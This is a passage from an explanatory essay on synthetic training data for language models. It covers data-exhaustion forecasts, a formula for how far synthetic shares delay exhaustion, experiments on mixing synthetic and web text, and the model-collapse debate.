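Humans contribute the tasks, tests and grading to these methods. To train its competitive programming teacher, NVIDIA took contest problems with strong test cases and dropped those that the model already solved in all eight attempts. Training on the remaining 3,500 or so problems raised the teacher's score on a coding benchmark by 2.4 points. A token count would give almost no weight to the work of the people who wrote those problems and tests.

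Models are also taking over parts of this work. For one set of finance tasks in Nemotron 3.5 Super's training, a model wrote questions from company filings, and models helped check the answers. Developers would have to report who or what wrote the tasks and graded the attempts to show how much of the work depends on people.

Accurate grading during reinforcement learning may matter more than the quality of the synthetic text used earlier for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) tested hundreds of SFT set-ups, including some with numerical errors in the reasoning. Accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with accuracy after reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that developers can tolerate some errors in synthetic reasoning if the later stage checks final answers correctly, but they have not yet confirmed this on larger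 models and harder problems.

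## Experiments on replacing human text, and what they mean for data exhaustion

Whether synthetic text can prevent a shortage of human text depends on how fast developers use up the human text and how well synthetic text can replace it. The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that language models would fully use the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

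### The exhaustion argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The stock is finite. Villalobos and colleagues put it at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.
2. Training sets keep growing. They had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024.
3. Other data cannot replace human text.

Growing from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens at 2.4-fold a year takes 3.9 years. That gives 2028, which is also the median date in the team's more detailed model.

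The 300 trillion estimate is based on the indexed web, which holds about 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on after deduplication, and that training on it repeatedly can make it worth up to five times as many tokens. Taking 20% and a factor of three, for example, gives 306 trillion. The estimate already includes repetition, so developers can't count on stretching it several times further by training for more epochs.

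In 2022, the team expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, based on a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. It revised this forecast after other researchers found that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections, and that models can train on the same text several times without much harm. The date also depends on how developers train. Many overtrain, which means using a smaller model and more text than would be optimal for the available computation, because the finished model is cheaper to run. If they overtrain by a factor of 5, the stock lasts until 2027. If they overtrain by a factor of 100, it lasts only until 2025.

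Epoch AI does not appear to have revised the stock estimate since. In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that finding data for the largest training runs of 2030 may be challenging, but that synthetic data and other media such as images and video should solve the problem. Google DeepMind commissioned that study, according to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*. Villalobos and colleagues were also optimistic about substitutes for human text in their 2024 forecast of data exhaustion, although they thought synthetic data had so far reliably helped only in fairly narrow fields like mathematics and coding.

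### How far a synthetic share moves the date

Suppose that training sets grow by a factor of $g$ each year and that a constant share $s$ of the tokens is synthetic. Suppose also that a synthetic token is worth as much as a human one and uses up no extra human text. Then only $1-s$ of each training set has to come from the stock $S$. Starting from a training set of size $D_0$, human text runs out after $t$ years, when

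$$(1-s)\,D_0\,g^{t} = S$$

Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\ln(S/D_0)}{\ln g} + \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)}{\ln g}$$

The first term is the time to exhaustion without synthetic data, and the second is the delay that synthetic data buys.

| Synthetic share | Delay if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6 years | 0.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 0.8 years | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
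| 90% | 2.6 years | 3.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 99% | 5.3 years | 6.6 years | 11.4 years |

The synthetic shares calculated for phi-4, Nemotron 3 Nano and Soofi S, between about a third and 55%, would therefore delay data exhaustion by roughly half a year to a little over a year at the two faster growth rates. This is a surprisingly short delay for such a large change in training data, because exponential growth soon offsets any fixed reduction in the use of human text.

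A rising synthetic share could do more than a fixed one to delay data exhaustion. If training sets double in size every year, the human share has to halve every year to keep the amount of human text constant. Starting from an even split, the synthetic share would have to reach 94% in three years.

Slower growth in token counts would also help, and developers who disclose their counts show some sign of it. None of the later models in the pretraining table used more than the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for Qwen3 in April 2025. The leading closed developers may well have used more.

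### What models lose without web text

The delay formula assumes that synthetic and human tokens are equally valuable. Microsoft tested something close to this assumption while developing phi-4, by training two 13-billion-parameter models without any ordinary web text. One was trained only on synthetic data, repeated more than 20 times, and the other on equal parts synthetic data and web rewrites. Abdin and colleagues compared both with phi-3-medium, an earlier model trained on web and synthetic text.

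| Benchmark | Subject | Synthetic only | Synthetic and web rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programming | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions | +4.0 | +4.1 |
| MMLU | Academic questions | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | −14.8 | −7.7 |

Some of the gains may come from better synthetic data rather than from leaving out web data, because the new models used newer synthetic data than phi-3-medium did. The drop on TriviaQA is stronger evidence of the effect of leaving out web data, since it occurred despite the better synthetic data. Including web rewrites halved that drop, probably because they carry over facts from a wide range of pages, while exercises and worked solutions concentrate on reasoning. Abdin and colleagues also found that models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more.

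On academic questions, models did better with extra passes over the synthetic data than with fresh web text. In smaller experiments, the team continued training from the same starting model with a fixed set of synthetic text, repeated either 4 or 12 times, and filled the remaining budget with new web pages. The runs with 12 repeats scored higher on MMLU at each model size, even though they included less new text.

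The phi-4 team had to balance these effects when it designed the final training mixture. It held a quarter of the mixture fixed and varied the rest in runs of one trillion tokens. Compared with the final mixture, filling the rest with synthetic data raised the average benchmark score by 0.8 points but lowered TriviaQA by 3.0. Filling it with both synthetic data and web text left the average unchanged, raised TriviaQA by 6.9 and lowered HumanEval by 4.3. The team accepted a slightly lower average than the synthetic-heavy mixture gave because it wanted the model to know more facts.

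A more recent experiment is more favourable to purely synthetic training. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the company Pleias and several universities generated SYNTH, a dataset of nearly 80 billion tokens, from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a small number of other documents. They trained a 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH and two identical models on human text, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even after the other two had received extra training in following instructions.

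It still lagged well behind the best open model of similar size on tests of broad web knowledge, which the researchers attribute to the limited set of sources. The advantage also depends on the test. When Niklaus and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on SYNTH for 21 billion tokens, it scored 10.0 on their benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for training on DCLM, a widely used collection of filtered web pages. SYNTH consists largely of questions, answers and reasoning traces, and about a fifth of it is not in English, so English tests designed for ordinary pretrained models may put it at a disadvantage.

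### The best share when human text is plentiful

Two larger sets of experiments varied the synthetic share. Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models on mixtures with 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% synthetic text, and at more closely spaced percentages. They measured loss on unseen text, where lower loss means better prediction.

Replacing all web text with rephrased text brought no improvement, and replacing it with model-written textbooks made the loss clearly worse. Mixing synthetic text with web text worked better. At larger data budgets, models trained on a mix with one-third rephrased text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. However, the web text was unfiltered, so ordinary filtering might have achieved some of this gain. A mix with 33% textbooks did better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with 67% textbooks remained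 worse.

On the finer grid, the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%, though this is approximate because the grid had no point between 20% and 50%. For question-and-answer rewrites, the best share fell from about 50% to 30% as models and data budgets grew. A high synthetic share also hurt larger models more, which matters when extrapolating to leading models.

Niklaus and colleagues found a much higher optimal share of synthetic text. They mixed web pages with tables, mathematics problems, tutorials and FAQs that a model had generated from such pages. Every mixture from 10% to 90% synthetic beat DCLM's score of 13.8. The average score was 15.1 at 10% synthetic, 16.4 at 50%, 16.8 at both 60% and 80%, and 16.7 at 90%. The difference between 16.7 and 16.8 is well within the variation between repeated runs. The web pages alone scored only 11.8, so comparing the mixtures with DCLM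 understates how much the synthetic text helped.

In a separate test with a different generator, removing the last of the web text by going from 50% to 100% synthetic lowered scores by 0.1 to 2.0 points, depending on the format. The largest drops were in reading comprehension for the tutorial and FAQ formats, and in answering questions about tables for the table format. Scores on common-sense tests mostly fell too, but by less.

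| | Kang and colleagues | Niklaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size in the search for the best share | 0.2B to 1B | 1.2B |
| Trained tokens | 1B to 50B | 21B |
| Human text | Unfiltered web pages | Pages rated highly for educational quality |
| Generator | Mistral 7B | SmolLM2 1.7B |
| Synthetic formats | Wikipedia-style text, questions and answers, textbooks | Tables, mathematics problems, tutorials, FAQs |
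| Measure | Loss on human-written text | 12 benchmarks |
| Best synthetic share | About 30% for rephrased text | 60% to 80% |

The difference in measures probably explains much of this gap. Loss on human-written text measures how well a model predicts all the variety of human writing, including odd formats and rare words. Benchmarks mostly consist of questions, and many of the synthetic documents contain questions with answers. The table format, for example, raised the score on one reading-comprehension test by 18.7 points over DCLM. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that resembles the test.

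The generator and prompt also matter. SmolLM2 produced better training text than five other models of roughly similar size, and the structured formats beat Wikipedia-style rewriting. A developer with a weaker rephrasing method should expect the best share of synthetic text to be lower. Neither experiment can establish one best share for all models.

DatologyAI's BeyondWeb is another prominent argument for rephrasing, but the company has a commercial interest in the result. Niklaus and colleagues tested two prompts based on it in even mixtures with web text. With a 1-billion-parameter generator, the prompt to continue a document scored 13.7 and the prompt to summarize it scored 13.0, and neither beat DCLM. With a 12-billion-parameter generator, the continuation prompt scored 14.8. The experiment did not test DatologyAI's full method, so it shows only that rephrasing does not automatically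 beat good web text.

### What rephrasing adds when human text is scarce

More web text was always available in these experiments, but developers facing data exhaustion would not have that option. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this situation in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They limited human text to 200 million tokens, allowed as much computation as was useful, and looked for the best 300-million-parameter model they could train.

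With human text alone, repeated as often as it helped, the loss on new web text was 3.55. The team then had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. This reduced the loss to 3.41, after which further rewrites seemed to help little.

To express the gain as an amount of data, Kim and colleagues used an earlier estimate of how loss falls with the amount of human text $D$ when computation is unlimited:

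$$L(D) = \frac{1.30}{D^{0.23}} + 1.89$$

They calculated the $D$ that corresponds to each loss and divided one by the other. The 32 rewrites were worth 1.48 times as much human text as the model actually had.

The team got more from the same supply by joining texts from one source into a "megadocument". One version placed all the rewrites of a document before the original and raised the factor to 1.64. In the other, a model inserted explanations between consecutive parts of the original, connecting each part to the next. This version raised the factor to 1.80, and the gains showed fewer signs of levelling off.

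These factors exclude the gain from repetition, because the model trained on human text alone had already repeated it as often as was useful. Each factor therefore multiplies the effective stock of human text. If training sets double each year, a factor of 1.48 delays exhaustion by about 0.6 years, and a factor of 1.80 delays it by about 0.8 years.

Rewrites averaged 708 tokens and originals 1,243, so 32 rewrites per document gave the model about 18 synthetic tokens for every human one. If those tokens had been worth as much as new human text, the supply would have grown about 19-fold rather than 1.48-fold. In the best run with simple rewrites, about 71% of the trained tokens were synthetic. The delay formula gives 1.8 years for that share, so it overestimates the delay when most synthetic tokens come from repeatedly rewriting the same documents.

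Kim and colleagues measured loss on human text, as Kang and colleagues did, but their best mixtures contained far more than 30% synthetic text. Their alternative to adding more rewrites was to repeat the same 200 million tokens again, which helps much less than adding new text. Scarcity of human text probably raises the best synthetic share, even though each synthetic token adds little.

It is unclear whether the result would hold for large models. The generator had trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so it could pass on knowledge that the human text in the experiment did not contain. That would make rephrasing look better than it would be if the world's text were running out. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained more from the same synthetic text than the 300-million-parameter one did. A generator also does not always need to be stronger than the model it helps to train.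 Kim and colleagues also point to an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a small set of articles for its own further training. Its accuracy on questions about them rose by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% from repeating the originals.

### Model collapse

A common objection is that training on synthetic text damages models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models over several generations lose the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produce narrow or meaningless text. According to Kang and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues later found signs of collapse in a small model even when only 1% of its training data was synthetic.

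In the main reply, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argue that collapse depends on replacing the data. Errors accumulate if each generation trains only on the output of the one before, but they stay bounded if developers keep the original human text and add synthetic text to it. The second approach is much closer to what developers do, since the training mixtures for phi-4, Nemotron 3 Nano and Soofi S all included a large amount of human text.

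The mixing experiments support the reply for rephrased text. Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration when they combined it with web text, and they project that the best such mixture would eventually reach a lower loss than web text alone. Textbook-style data behaved somewhat as the collapse theory predicts. But the experiments covered only one generation of training, whereas the theory predicts collapse over many generations.

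Diversity can shrink even within one generation. When Niklaus and colleagues asked Qwen 3 for 10,000 mathematics problems, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, and there were only 40 different openings. SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings, but only 57% of its equations were correct, compared with 79% of Qwen 3's. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still scored higher. Checking synthetic text only for accuracy could therefore miss what makes it useful.

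### The human text that rephrasing still needs

Rephrasing is limited more by a lack of new facts than by the amount of source text. *It's All Training* generated roughly 1,000 tokens for each token of its source passages. A developer can always ask for another rewrite, but it will contain few facts that are not already in the source or in the generator's training data.

Rephrasing could also enlarge the stock by making poor pages usable. Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with rewrites of low-quality pages, and the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. The Epoch AI forecast excludes 60% to 90% of web text because of its low quality. If rephrasing made all the excluded text as useful as the rest, the stock would grow by a factor of 2.5 to 10. That would delay exhaustion by 1.3 to 3.3 years if training sets double every year. This is an upper limit, since many of the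 excluded pages presumably contain little worth rewriting.

Synthetic text meant to teach reasoning seems to need better source material. For phi-4, Abdin and colleagues found it "absolutely crucial" to start from clean and correct human text, because small errors in it could severely damage the synthetic documents. An error in a worked solution can invalidate every later step, whereas a rewritten web page may still be useful with one wrong detail.

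Abdin and colleagues report that human-written questions were substantially more effective for training than synthetic ones. Adding rewritten versions of the human questions also helped, but less than the originals had.
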